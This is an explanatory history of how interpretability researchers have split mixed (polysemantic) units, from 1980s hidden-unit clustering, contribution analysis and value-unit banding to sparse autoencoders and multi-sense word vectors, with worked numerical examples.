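# How researchers split mixed units in neural networks before sparse dictionary learning

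## What a mixed unit is and three ways to split one

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple elements called units or neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it and outputs one number, its activation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, have long hoped to understand a network by finding what each unit responds to, such as dog snouts or the past tense. This is difficult because many units are mixed, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. From the late 1980s, researchers tried a series of techniques to separate those things. Around 2023 the sparse autoencoder became the usual tool. It is a small second network that describes a layer's activations as sums of a few parts from a large set. In 2026 several researchers argued that most neurons had never needed splitting.

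### Units, activations and features

In an example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), a unit receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below and multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products add up to 0.666. The ReLU function then turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit's activation is 0.666. Two neighbouring units with different weights output 1.57 and 0 for the same input. Together the three activations form a vector, (0.67, 1.57, 0), or a point in three-dimensional space. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of units, so its vector has as many dimensions. In a convolutional network, a common kind for images, "unit" usually means a filter that slides across the picture and produces a map of numbers. Some researchers call that a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position in the map.

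A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "cat face" or "past tense". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three more precise definitions. The first counts any function of the input, so "cat plus car" would be a feature, though they thought of it as a mixture. The second counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out properties that a network represents but people don't understand. They settled, loosely, on the third, which counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. They also took each feature to have a direction in the space of activations. When two features are present, their vectors add.

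Here is a layer small enough to draw. It has two units and represents three features. A picture of a cat gives the activations (1, 0), a car gives (1, 1) and a dog gives (0, 1). Unit 1 outputs 1 for cats and 1 for cars, which makes it a mixed unit, or in the field's own jargon a polysemantic one. (Unit 2, which responds to cars and dogs, is mixed too.)

### One meaning with many looks, or several meanings

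The best-known mixed unit is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it detects something these have in common, such as shine or roundness, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared element. Language models also have mixed units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text.

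Mixed units make it hard to trace how a network computes. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one link between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

But a unit can respond to very different pictures and still have one meaning. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls these different-looking groups of pictures facets. In a classifier of photographs, the unit that signals "grocery store" responds both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park. The "bell pepper" unit responds to red, yellow and green peppers, on the plant or on a cutting board. OpenAI reported a more abstract case in 2021 in CLIP, a vision system that links images with text, where one unit responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

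The grocery store unit is an easy case because it is an output of the network, and the people who labelled the photographs fixed its meaning in advance. Units in the middle of a network have no label. Sorting the images that excite one will produce groups whether the unit has one meaning or five, so somebody has to judge whether the groups belong together. Cat faces and cat legs presumably do, but most people would say that car fronts don't belong with them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the answer can depend on what one chooses to count as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that shows only in the computation they support.

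It also helps to look at a unit's contribution, which is its effect on an output for a given input. In the simplest case, this is its activation times its outgoing weight. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a language-model neuron that is active both for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron increases the output for "John" in both cases, because the tool is John the Ripper and the evangelist is John.

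### Superposition and other causes

The most influential explanation for mixed units is the superposition hypothesis, that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. This is still the standard account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as m features in d dimensions, with m much larger than d. The toy layer above is a small example, with three features in two dimensions.

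A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, which leaves room for many more features than dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. This interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they seldom occur together.

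Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks, which they trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

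Mixed units can also arise without superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats mixed units and superposition as related but distinct. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different word. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for only one feature, but ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron. Chance may also play a part. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce mixed units even when a layer has more units than features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), rejects superposition as the explanation for the mixed units in InceptionV1, the network that contains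 the cat-and-car unit.

The reason a unit is mixed affects which way of splitting it is suitable. Searching for more directions than there are units makes the most sense if superposition caused the mixing.

### Three things that splitting can mean

Some researchers divide a unit's range of activation. If a unit outputs about 1 for cats and about 3 for cars, a cut at 2 gives two bands, each with its own meaning. The cut can also be at zero, since some neurons take negative values, and Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative sides as separate "poles". Earlier observations suggested that this might work. The contributors' note to Goh, Olah and colleagues' *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that values below zero, before the ReLU removes them, are often interpretable, and that some neurons behave differently at medium and strong activation. In the toy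 layer, bands can't separate cats from cars, because unit 1 outputs 1 for both.

Other researchers use information from outside the unit to sort the inputs that excite it. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the images behind each unit's response using the activations of a whole layer. This also works in the toy layer, where the pictures that excite unit 1 lie at (1, 0) and (1, 1), and unit 2's activation separates them. Tigges and colleagues instead group a neuron's firings by the upstream neurons that drive them and the downstream neurons that use them, and call the groups modes. Both methods keep the unit in the description and give it a list of meanings.

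The remaining option is to describe the layer by new directions instead of its units. The toy layer's activations become amounts of cat, car and dog, measured along (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so we no longer need to ask what unit 1 means. Sparse autoencoders work this way. The directions may be less mixed than the units, but they describe the network less directly, because it still computes with its units.

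### One formula for several methods

Sorting inputs and finding new directions look like different activities. A single formula covers much of both. Write the activation vectors of all the examples side by side as the columns of a matrix X. Choose a set of vectors, called atoms, as the columns of a second matrix D. For each example, choose weights that give the amount of each atom, and collect them in a third matrix A. Then make the squared error

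‖X − DA‖²

as small as possible. DA is the reconstruction, and the formula adds up the squared gaps between it and the real activations. What distinguishes one method from another is the set of values it permits in D and A.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) introduced this form for concept extraction methods, in different notation, in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They listed four sets of constraints, one each for k-means clustering, principal component analysis (atoms at right angles to one another), non-negative factorisation and sparse autoencoders. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) restates the result that most unsupervised concept extraction methods are dictionary learning under different constraints.

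A photograph of a cat sitting on a car brings out the differences. Its activations are (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1).

| Method | What it permits | Its account of (2, 1), given the atoms cat, car and dog |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | One active weight per example, equal to 1 | Car |
| Mixture model | A probability for each source, adding up to 1 | Probably car, possibly cat |
| Non-negative factorisation | Atoms and weights at or above zero | Cat plus car, or twice cat plus dog, or a blend |
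| Dictionary learning | A few active weights | Cat plus car, given a penalty on total weight |

K-means works when every picture shows one feature. The activations fall on three points, and three clusters recover cat, car and dog. The picture of the cat on the car fits none of them. K-means assigns it to the car cluster, whose centre is nearest (at a squared distance of 1, compared with 2 for the cat and 4 for the dog), so the assignment doesn't record the cat. A fourth cluster could hold "cat on a car", but it would be a separate category with no link to the cat and car clusters. Fel and colleagues make the general point that a method with one concept per example cannot capture compositions.

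A mixture model is less abrupt. It assumes that each example comes from one hidden source and calculates the probability of each source. (Strictly, it is only related to the formula, since researchers usually fit it by maximising likelihood.) If the three sources are equally common and each is a round bell curve with standard deviation 1, the picture is a car with probability 0.55, a cat with probability 0.33 and a dog with probability 0.12. These probabilities express uncertainty about which one thing the picture shows, so they can't record that it shows two.

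Non-negative factorisation does allow atoms to add up, but here it allows too many exact solutions. Cat plus car gives (2, 1), and so does twice cat plus dog, or any blend of the two sums, all with zero error. If the method has only two atoms to place, it can return the original units, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which rebuild every picture exactly but leave the car without an atom. Since many solutions reconstruct this layer perfectly, choosing among them requires a criterion other than reconstruction error.

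Dictionary learning chooses among the possible splits by sparsity, a preference for few active weights. This rules out the blends, which need all three atoms, but doesn't separate cat plus car from dog plus twice cat, which use two atoms each. A penalty on the total weight favors cat plus car, whose weights add up to 2 rather than 3. Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders with such a penalty. They also fixed every atom at length one, which would raise the car's weight to about 1.41 and the total for cat plus car to 2.41, still less than 3.

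The same preference can give a wrong answer. A cat next to a dog produces (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), exactly what a car produces. The sparser reading is "car", which needs one active weight instead of two. No algorithm or later layer that receives only those two numbers can tell the two cases apart, so preferring the sparser reading relies on cars being more common than cats with dogs. Elhage and colleagues note that when more features are present at once than the arrangement can tolerate, one activation vector has several possible reconstructions.

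### Fifty-six patterns or ten atoms

With three features, the difference between the number of clusters and the number of atoms is small, but it grows quickly. Suppose there are ten features, each present or absent, with at most two in any picture. One pattern has no features, ten have one and 45 have two, for a total of 56. Clustering has to find all 56 and needs enough examples of each, while dictionary learning needs only ten atoms. If up to three features can appear together, there are 176 patterns but still ten atoms.

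Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, makes the general point that n features can form exponentially many combinations, yet a person can understand them as n separate parts. Olah also notes a tension with superposition. If features combine freely, they use every region of the activation space, and a layer has room for only one feature per unit. Extra features fit only because most combinations are rare, which leaves regions of the space free for them.

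A dictionary has no advantage over clustering when each input shows only one feature, because ten clusters then work as well as ten atoms. It is also hard to use, because finding the sparsest weights for an example is NP-hard even when the atoms are known, as Bricken and colleagues note. Nobody knows an efficient exact method for NP-hard problems, so in practice researchers use approximations.

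## 1986 to 1995: clusters, contributions and bands in hidden units

Mixed units did not surprise the researchers who first looked inside trained networks. In the 1980s many of them were connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units instead of rules and symbols, and who expected each concept to be spread over many units. They were mainly interested in hidden units, which lie between a network's inputs and its outputs. Hinton (1989) explained that older learning methods could only link representations that people had specified beforehand. Newer methods, above all back-propagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to correct its weights, let a network form its own representations in the hidden units. Researchers then had to work out what these representations were.

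In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that, whereas one symbol stands for one concept in a conventional program, the activities of many units together serve as one symbol in a connectionist network. He called each of those activities a "subsymbol". Piercey and Dawson (1999) explain in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* that a single unit's activity is unintelligible by itself, because its meaning depends on which other units are active at the same time. If this theory is right, researchers should expect to find mixed units.

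If the theory was right, trained networks would be very hard to read. In 1993, Shultz and Elman added another difficulty in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, that a network retrained from a different random start arrives at a different solution. Mozer and Smolensky joked in 1989 that when you open up a network, as with a brain, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* quotes the joke alongside McCloskey's more serious complaint from 1991 that a network nobody can analyse shouldn't count as a theory of human thinking.

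### Clustering the hidden patterns of NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce English. It took in seven letters at a time and learned to output the sound of the middle one, such as /k/ for the "c" in "cat". It had 80 hidden units between the letters and the sounds. The network they analysed got 95 percent of the sounds right on 1,000 common words.

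For any one input, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could say exactly what a few units did, such as one that became active only for vowels. But most units were involved in several regularities at once, so the two researchers studied the pattern of activity across all 80 instead.

They averaged each hidden unit's activation over all occurrences of each letter-to-sound correspondence in the training words, such as "c" pronounced /k/. This produced 79 vectors of 80 numbers. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the two closest vectors or groups until only one group is left. The distance between two groups was the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other.

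For example, suppose a layer has two units, and the averages are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) for two vowels and (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.6) for two consonants. The vowels are 0.14 apart, so they join first. The consonants are 0.32 apart and join next. The two groups join last, at a distance of 1.13. This large jump in distance indicates that the main division is between vowels and consonants.

The same happened in NETtalk, where the top of the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Further down, the vowels were grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starts. The weights were completely different, and the researchers could not match units with the same function across networks. Yet the three trees were the same apart from some details. They concluded that the common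 properties of such networks lie in groups of units and should not be expected in single units.

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, looked more closely at a version of NETtalk with one output unit for each sound. Training the earlier network to output properties such as voicing had given it information about which sounds were alike, but the new version got no such information. Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 sounds across 1,000 words not used in training, then clustered the sounds by how strongly their averages correlated. Vowels again separated from nearly all the consonants. The vowels then divided by tongue position, first front from back and then high from low, while the consonants grouped around the letters that usually spell them.

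This is roughly the reverse of the earlier tree, which grouped vowels by letter and consonants by sound. Both trees separated vowels from consonants, but the lower branches may well depend on the output code and on what was averaged, since the two studies differed in both.

Rosenberg also checked the result in two ways that did not involve hidden units. The first used the network's errors, since a network that represents two vowels similarly should tend to mistake one for the other. The errors followed the tongue's position and height to some extent, although the fits narrowly missed statistical significance. The second check used no network. Rosenberg counted how often the dictionary spells each of ten vowels with each letter, and put these counts through the same kind of analysis. The counts predicted how far forward the tongue is with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the hidden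 units, and the tongue's height with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.96. Much of the vowel map was therefore already present in English spelling, and the network probably added mostly to the height. A comparison like Rosenberg's is needed to tell whether a cluster in a layer is just a cluster in the data.

In 1988, Gorman and Sejnowski also used clustering to study a network that distinguished sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock. Their data set contained only 208 echoes.

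Because this method describes the whole layer, it doesn't separate the roles of a mixed unit. The tree shows that NETtalk distinguishes vowels from consonants, but not which of several regularities a particular unit is taking part in when it becomes active. If a unit responds to "c" as /k/ only after certain letters, averaging also mixes those cases with all the others. The researchers chose the 79 correspondences and the 48 sounds in advance, so the tree could not show a distinction that cut across them.

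### Sanger's contributions

A hidden unit can be very active without making any difference, because the connection to the next unit may be weak. If one unit has an activation of 0.9 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, it adds 0.09 to the output unit's total. Another with an activation of only 0.3 and a weight of 2 adds 0.6. In 1989 Dennis Sanger proposed analysing these contributions instead of activations or weights alone. As Shultz and Elman describe it, the contribution of hidden unit j to output unit k for input i is

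c = w × a × (2t − 1)

where w is the weight from j to k, a is the activation of j for input i, and t is the correct value of the output, either 0 or 1. The last factor is +1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the right answer, and a negative one pushes it away.

Sanger applied this to a small version of NETtalk. The contributions formed a three-dimensional array of output units, hidden units and inputs. Sanger cut the array into two-dimensional slices and ran principal component analysis on each, which finds the few directions along which the data vary most. A slice for one output unit is a table of hidden units against inputs, and its components are sets of hidden units that affect that output together. A slice for one hidden unit is a table of output units against inputs, and its components are sets of outputs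 that the unit affects together, which can be read as the unit's separate jobs. Analyzing a hidden unit's slice comes close to splitting a mixed unit, but it separates the unit's effects instead of the things that excite it.

The split depends heavily on the factor for the correct answer, however. Suppose a hidden unit has weights of 2 and −1 to two output units, and activations of 1 and 0.5 on two inputs. Weight times activation gives (2, −1) for the first input and (1, −0.5) for the second, which is the same pattern at half the strength. Other inputs also change only the pattern's strength, because the weights are fixed. Without the factor for the correct answer, the slice therefore has a single component and there is nothing to separate. Now suppose the correct outputs are (1, 0) for the first input and (1, 1) for the second. With the factor included, the contributions become (2, 1) and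 (1, −0.5), which are different patterns. The method can therefore separate the unit's jobs only by using the correct answers, which a network doesn't have when it is running.

Shultz and Elman adapted the method to networks that add hidden units one at a time during training, each in its own layer and directly connected to the output. They replaced Sanger's array with one flat table, with a row for each weight into an output unit and a column for each input. In one test, the two-spirals problem, their networks learned to classify all 194 points by which of two interlocking spirals they lay on. The components showed that the networks exploited the symmetry of the spirals, but not how they distinguished one spiral from the other. Shultz and Elman suspected that multiplying by the sign of the correct answer was hiding part of the solution.

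Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, left out the sign. This gave clearer results on easier problems, but the spirals still did not separate. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, found a further problem with the earlier analyses, which had used correlations. Correlations rescale every row of the table to the same spread. Without the sign, a contribution is an activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so the rescaling cancels the size of the weight, and the analysis is more or less one of activations again. Their paper used covariances instead, which keep the size of the weight.

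This worked much better. In one problem, the network had to answer yes when exactly one of two numbers was high. Three components, one for the answer and one for each number, accounted for 96 percent of the variation. In another, the network compared a sum or a product with a third number. The largest component separated "greater" from "less", and the next separated multiplication from addition. On the spirals, two components put all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral on the correct side.

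Shultz and colleagues preferred the flat table partly because it characterises the whole network, whereas Sanger's slices characterise small parts of it. This was reasonable, since they wanted to find out what a network knows. One can still look up which hidden units are important in a component (in one network, three of them carried most of the yes-or-no answer). But they dropped the slice for a single hidden unit, which was the part of Sanger's method that bore most directly on mixed units.

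### Contributions with a sparse autoencoder

In 2026 several groups again studied what neurons contribute to the output, and one combined these contributions with dictionary learning. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues described their method, CODEC, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) and tried it mainly on ResNet-50, an image classifier with many layers. They don't cite Sanger, but they cite a 1988 paper by Lehky and Sejnowski for the idea that a unit has both a receptive field and a "projective field", meaning its effect on later units.

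Most units in a deep network have no direct connection to the output, so there is no single weight to multiply their activations by. Melander and colleagues instead use integrated gradients. This technique moves in small steps from a baseline input to the real image, measures at each step how much the output would change if the hidden unit's activation changed slightly, and adds up the effects. The total replaces weight times activation. Because the later layers are non-linear, the "weight" now varies with the image, so a unit's contribution is no longer a fixed multiple of its activation, as it was in Sanger's slice without the signs.

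They also met Sanger's three-dimensional array. ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes, and with 50,000 images this would mean 50 million contributions for every channel. They considered an array of that kind intractable and computed only the contribution to the class that the network ranks highest for each image. This leaves one table per layer, of channels against images. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions in each table, usually with three times as many atoms as channels, and trained others on the activations for comparison. (They call the atoms "modes", which is not the sense in which Tigges and colleagues use the word.)

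The two kinds of autoencoder rebuilt their data about equally well, explaining on average 85 percent of the variance for contributions and 84 percent for activations. In ResNet-50, however, atoms from contributions corresponded more closely to image classes, especially in the middle layers, though the autoencoder never had access to the labels. Melander and colleagues could also wipe out accuracy on a class by removing fewer channels when they chose the channels by contributions rather than by activations. For the class "black widow", they removed 2 percent of a layer's channels, chosen from the two contribution atoms that best matched the class. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, and accuracy on other classes hardly changed.

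In a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the atoms from activations matched the classes better than the atoms from contributions did, but removing their channels was less effective. In the deeper half of the network, removing an activation atom's channels from the main stream between layers harmed other classes more than the class the atom matched. Melander and colleagues suggest that some units that respond strongly to a class count against that class. If so, a label based on the images that excite a unit can describe the opposite of what the unit does.

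CODEC still describes groups of channels. A channel can belong to several atoms, which would give it a list of roles much as Sanger's slices did, but Melander and colleagues did not pursue this for single channels. Computing the contributions for ResNet-50 takes about four hours on one graphics processor, while training the autoencoder for a layer takes a few minutes. For language models, the researchers have only measured how long this computation takes.

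### Dividing a unit's range into bands

In 1995, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced a method for networks of "value units". Of the methods from this period, it focused most closely on individual units. An ordinary unit of the time became more active as its total input rose. A value unit has a bell-shaped response, so it is most active at one total input and its activity falls towards zero on either side. Berkeley describes the procedure in five steps.

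1. Train a network of value units on the problem.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again and record the activation of each hidden unit.
3. Draw a plot for each hidden unit with one dot per pattern, placed from left to right by activation. A random vertical shift keeps the dots from covering one another.
4. Look for bands, which are separate clumps of dots.
5. For each band, find the "definite features" that its patterns share.

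Definite features come in two kinds. A unary definite feature is a single input bit that has the same value for every pattern in the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of input bits that are always equal or always opposite within the band. The bits themselves can vary from pattern to pattern, so the method can detect facts such as "these two letters are the same".

The test case was a set of 576 short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units, and it learned to classify each argument by type and validity. Hidden unit 8 had three clearly separate bands.

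| Band of unit 8 | Patterns | Mean activation | Input bits 3 and 4 | Connective in the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0, 1 | OR |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1, 1 | IF...THEN |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1, 0 | NOT BOTH...AND |

Bits 3 and 4 encode the connective in the first sentence. Both bits are constant within each band, so each band has two unary definite features that together identify the connective. The three bands account for all 576 patterns, so the unit's activation alone is enough to identify the connective. Someone who examined only the patterns that activate the unit most would call it a detector for NOT BOTH...AND and miss that it also distinguishes OR from IF...THEN, with activations of 0.03 and 0.11.

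Berkeley says that unit 8 was not typical. Unit 3 is a less tidy case. Its band A contains 456 patterns with a median activation of zero and has no definite features at all. Band C, at 0.99, contains 86 patterns in which the first letter of the first sentence returns in the conclusion and the second letter returns in the second sentence, as in "B or C; not C; therefore B". Band B, at 0.81, has only 12 patterns. They share those two properties and several more, including the connective OR and a negated first letter. (The three counts add up to 554, which leaves 22 patterns unaccounted for.)

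Every pattern in band B also fits the description of band C. So we can learn from the definite features what the patterns in a band have in common, but not always what puts a pattern in that band. Several other units also had large bands near zero with no definite features. Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues took these bands to hold whatever the unit's other bands were not sensitive to.

The bands were more informative in combination. All valid arguments of the form called modus ponens, like the one about A and B above, produced the same bands in the ten hidden units, numbered 0 to 9: A, A, B, A, A, A, A, B, B, A. From the definite features of these bands, Berkeley derives the rule the network used. Under this rule, the connective must be IF...THEN, the second sentence must repeat the first part of the first sentence, including any "not", and the conclusion must repeat the letter of the second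 part. The textbook rule also requires the conclusion to include a "not" exactly when the second part does. The network did not learn this condition because the training set never required it. The result is unusually exact for the methods in this history, since it identifies both the rule and the one condition the network lacked.

The banding method depended on favourable conditions. Dawson and Medler (1996) report in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* that banding was not typical of standard networks with ordinary units, and value units never came into wide use. The researchers found the bands by looking at the plots. Berkeley calls this arguably the most crucial step but gives no rule for where one band ends and the next begins. Later researchers used clustering algorithms to decide this. A definite feature must also hold for every pattern in a band, without exception. That is workable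 with 576 patterns and input bits that each mean something, but a single pixel in a photograph means very little, and no collection of photographs includes every possible one.

Even with value units, bands could remain mixed. Dawson and Medler trained a network with four hidden units to tell edible from inedible mushrooms, using 8,124 descriptions. One band of hidden unit 2 contained both poisonous mushrooms with a foul or musty smell and edible ones that smelled of almond or anise. Separating the two groups required combining this unit with another. Another band had more than a dozen definite features, several of them conditional on others, so it's debatable whether that band has a meaning in any useful sense.

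The same network shows why the bands near zero matter. Of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, 4,064 fell into the lowest band of all four hidden units. The network classified them as edible because none of its units had detected anything poisonous.

Berkeley thought that the bands brought subsymbols closer to ordinary symbols than Smolensky had supposed, since a band of unit 8 stands for a particular connective. Piercey and Dawson considered this premature and replied with a network of six hidden units, trained on 312 questions about family trees, such as "Who is Victoria's father?" The bands of two units mostly stood for particular families, which are easy to name, but the bands of the other four mostly covered mixed groups of questions. For example, one band of unit 2 contains questions about either parent of the woman in Victoria's place in the tree, and one band of unit 5 contains questions about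 nephews, uncles, brothers, fathers, sons and husbands. The question about Victoria's father falls into both bands, and neither is enough on its own to identify him.

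## 2010 to 2018: separating the senses of a word vector

Between 2010 and 2018, researchers in natural language processing worked on a similar problem with words. A word vector is a list of numbers, usually 50 to 300 of them, that represents one word. Programs learn these vectors from large amounts of text, on the principle that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings. The vectors for "river" and "canal" therefore end up close together. But "bank" has only one vector, although it can mean a lender or the side of a river.

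*Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues, 2015) describes the vector for "plant" as roughly an average of the word's uses in biology, manufacturing, power generation and so on. This averaging also distorts the vectors of other words. "Pollen" and "refinery" both have to be near "plant", so they can't be far from each other.

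The mixed unit in this work is a word's vector rather than a neuron, and unlike an activation, it stays the same in every sentence. The work matters to the history of mixed units because researchers tried clustering, mixture models and dictionary learning on the same problem. Four of the groups used the same copy of Wikipedia, from April 2010, with about 990 million words. Researchers could also compare their results with the senses listed in dictionaries, a kind of reference they lacked for units in the middle of a network.

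### Clustering a word's contexts

In *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, Reisinger and Mooney (2010) collected the occurrences of a word in the text, recorded which other words appeared in a ten-word window around each one, and sorted these contexts into K clusters. The centre of each cluster became one vector for the word. Setting K to 1 gives the ordinary single vector, and setting K to the number of occurrences gives each occurrence its own vector.

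They tested the vectors on 353 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the vectors rank the pairs as people do and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. With their better set of features, vectors from Wikipedia scored 0.53 with one cluster per word, 0.69 with five and 0.76 with 20. They also showed people a word in a sentence and asked them to choose between synonyms found with a single vector and synonyms found with clusters. People had no clear preference when the word had its most common meaning, which the single vector mostly reflected, but they preferred the synonyms from the clusters when it had a rarer meaning, such as a prison "cell".

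Like facets, however, clusters need not be separate meanings, and often they weren't senses that a dictionary would list. One cluster for "position" was about winds and gusts, apparently from reports on the positions of hurricanes. When Reisinger and Mooney compared their vectors with human judgements of how similar two uses of the same word were, the correlation was only 0.04. They suspected the finer distinctions were useful anyway, since these improved the similarity scores.

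Reisinger and Mooney's vectors were weighted word counts. Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*, used vectors of 50 numbers learned by a neural network. They represented each context by a weighted average of the ten nearest words' vectors, and sorted each word's contexts into ten clusters with a version of k-means that compares the directions of vectors. Then they relabelled the text, so that "bank" became "bank 1", "bank 2" and so on, and trained a separate vector for each label.

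They also built a test from similarity ratings for 2,003 pairs of words in sentences, because ratings for isolated words are hard to interpret when a word has several senses. In 241 of the pairs, both words are the same, as in a baseball bat and a bat that flies. The single vectors scored 0.586. With ten vectors per word, the score rose to 0.628, and to 0.657 when they weighted each sense by how well it fitted the sentence. But when they split word-count vectors using the same clusters, the score fell from 0.625 to 0.605. They also tried Reisinger and Mooney's clustering algorithm and got only 0.315.

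Huang and colleagues' method was slow, taking a week to learn the senses of 6,000 words. Neelakantan and colleagues did the clustering and the training together, which took six hours for vectors of 300 numbers. For each occurrence of a word, their program averages the vectors of the neighbouring words and finds which of the word's cluster centres is nearest to that average. It then updates only that centre and the vector for that sense. One version gives each word three senses. Another adds a sense whenever the average is farther from every existing centre than a threshold the researchers chose. This second version found four senses of "plant", whose nearest words included "pollen", "factory", "legume" and "hydroelectric" respectively. The "pollen" and "legume" senses could well count as one meaning.

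On the 2,003 pairs, the version with three senses scored 0.693, compared with 0.652 for skip-gram, the standard single-vector method that it extends. Averaging over all pairs of senses, without using the sentences, still scored 0.672, so about half of the gain didn't depend on knowing which sense a word had. Picking the single best sense for each word scored only 0.573, well below skip-gram, so the sense vectors were apparently more useful combined than separately.

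### Mixture models

A cluster assignment is all or nothing. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *A Probabilistic Model for Learning Multi-Prototype Word Embeddings*, gave each sense a probability instead. Their starting point was also skip-gram, which learns vectors by predicting a word's neighbours. In their version, each neighbour comes from one of the word's hidden senses:

P(o | w) = Σₖ πₖ P(o | w, k)

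Here o is the neighbour, w is the word, and πₖ is the share of w's uses that belong to sense k. Calculating P(o | w, k) directly would mean comparing o with every word in the vocabulary. To avoid this, the program puts all words at the ends of a branching tree and predicts the series of left and right turns that leads to o:

P(o | w, k) = Πₜ σ(bₜ uₜ · vₖ)

In this formula vₖ is the vector for sense k, uₜ is a vector for the t-th fork on the path, and bₜ is +1 or −1 depending on the turn. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. For M observed neighbours o₁ to o_M, the log-likelihood to maximise is

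L = Σₘ log Σₖ πₖ P(oₘ | w, k)

This is hard to maximise directly because nobody knows which sense produced which neighbour. Tian and colleagues used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current vectors to calculate the probability that neighbour m came from sense k:

γₘₖ = πₖ P(oₘ | w, k) / Σᵢ πᵢ P(oₘ | w, i)

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as if they were observed counts and improves the parameters:

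πₖ = (1/M) Σₘ γₘₖ

vₖ ← vₖ + η Σₘ γₘₖ Σₜ bₜ (1 − σ(bₜ uₜ · vₖ)) uₜ

The forks in the last formula are those on the path to neighbour m, and η is a small step size. The fork vectors change the same way, with u and v swapped.

Suppose "bank" has a river sense with a share of 0.2 and a money sense with a share of 0.8. The neighbour "water" has a probability of 0.01 under the river sense and 0.0005 under the money sense. Multiplying each by its sense's share gives 0.002 and 0.0004, so "water" belongs to the river sense with probability 0.83. If the two probabilities are swapped for "loan", it belongs to the river sense with probability 0.01. The new share of the river sense is the average of 0.83 and 0.01, or 0.42. "Water" then changes the river vector with a weight of 0.83 and the money vector with a weight of 0.17.

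Tian and colleagues gave ten senses to each of the 7,000 most frequent words. For "bank", they list one sense near "river" and "canal" with a share of 0.15, one near "citibank" and "jpmorgan" with 0.6, and one near "stock" and "exchange" with 0.25. On the 2,003 word pairs, the model scored 0.654, compared with 0.617 for single vectors of the same length and 0.657 for Huang and colleagues' clusters. It trained about three times as fast as Huang and colleagues' model. Picking the most likely sense gave 0.636, still better than the single vectors, so the separate senses were useful individually in this model.

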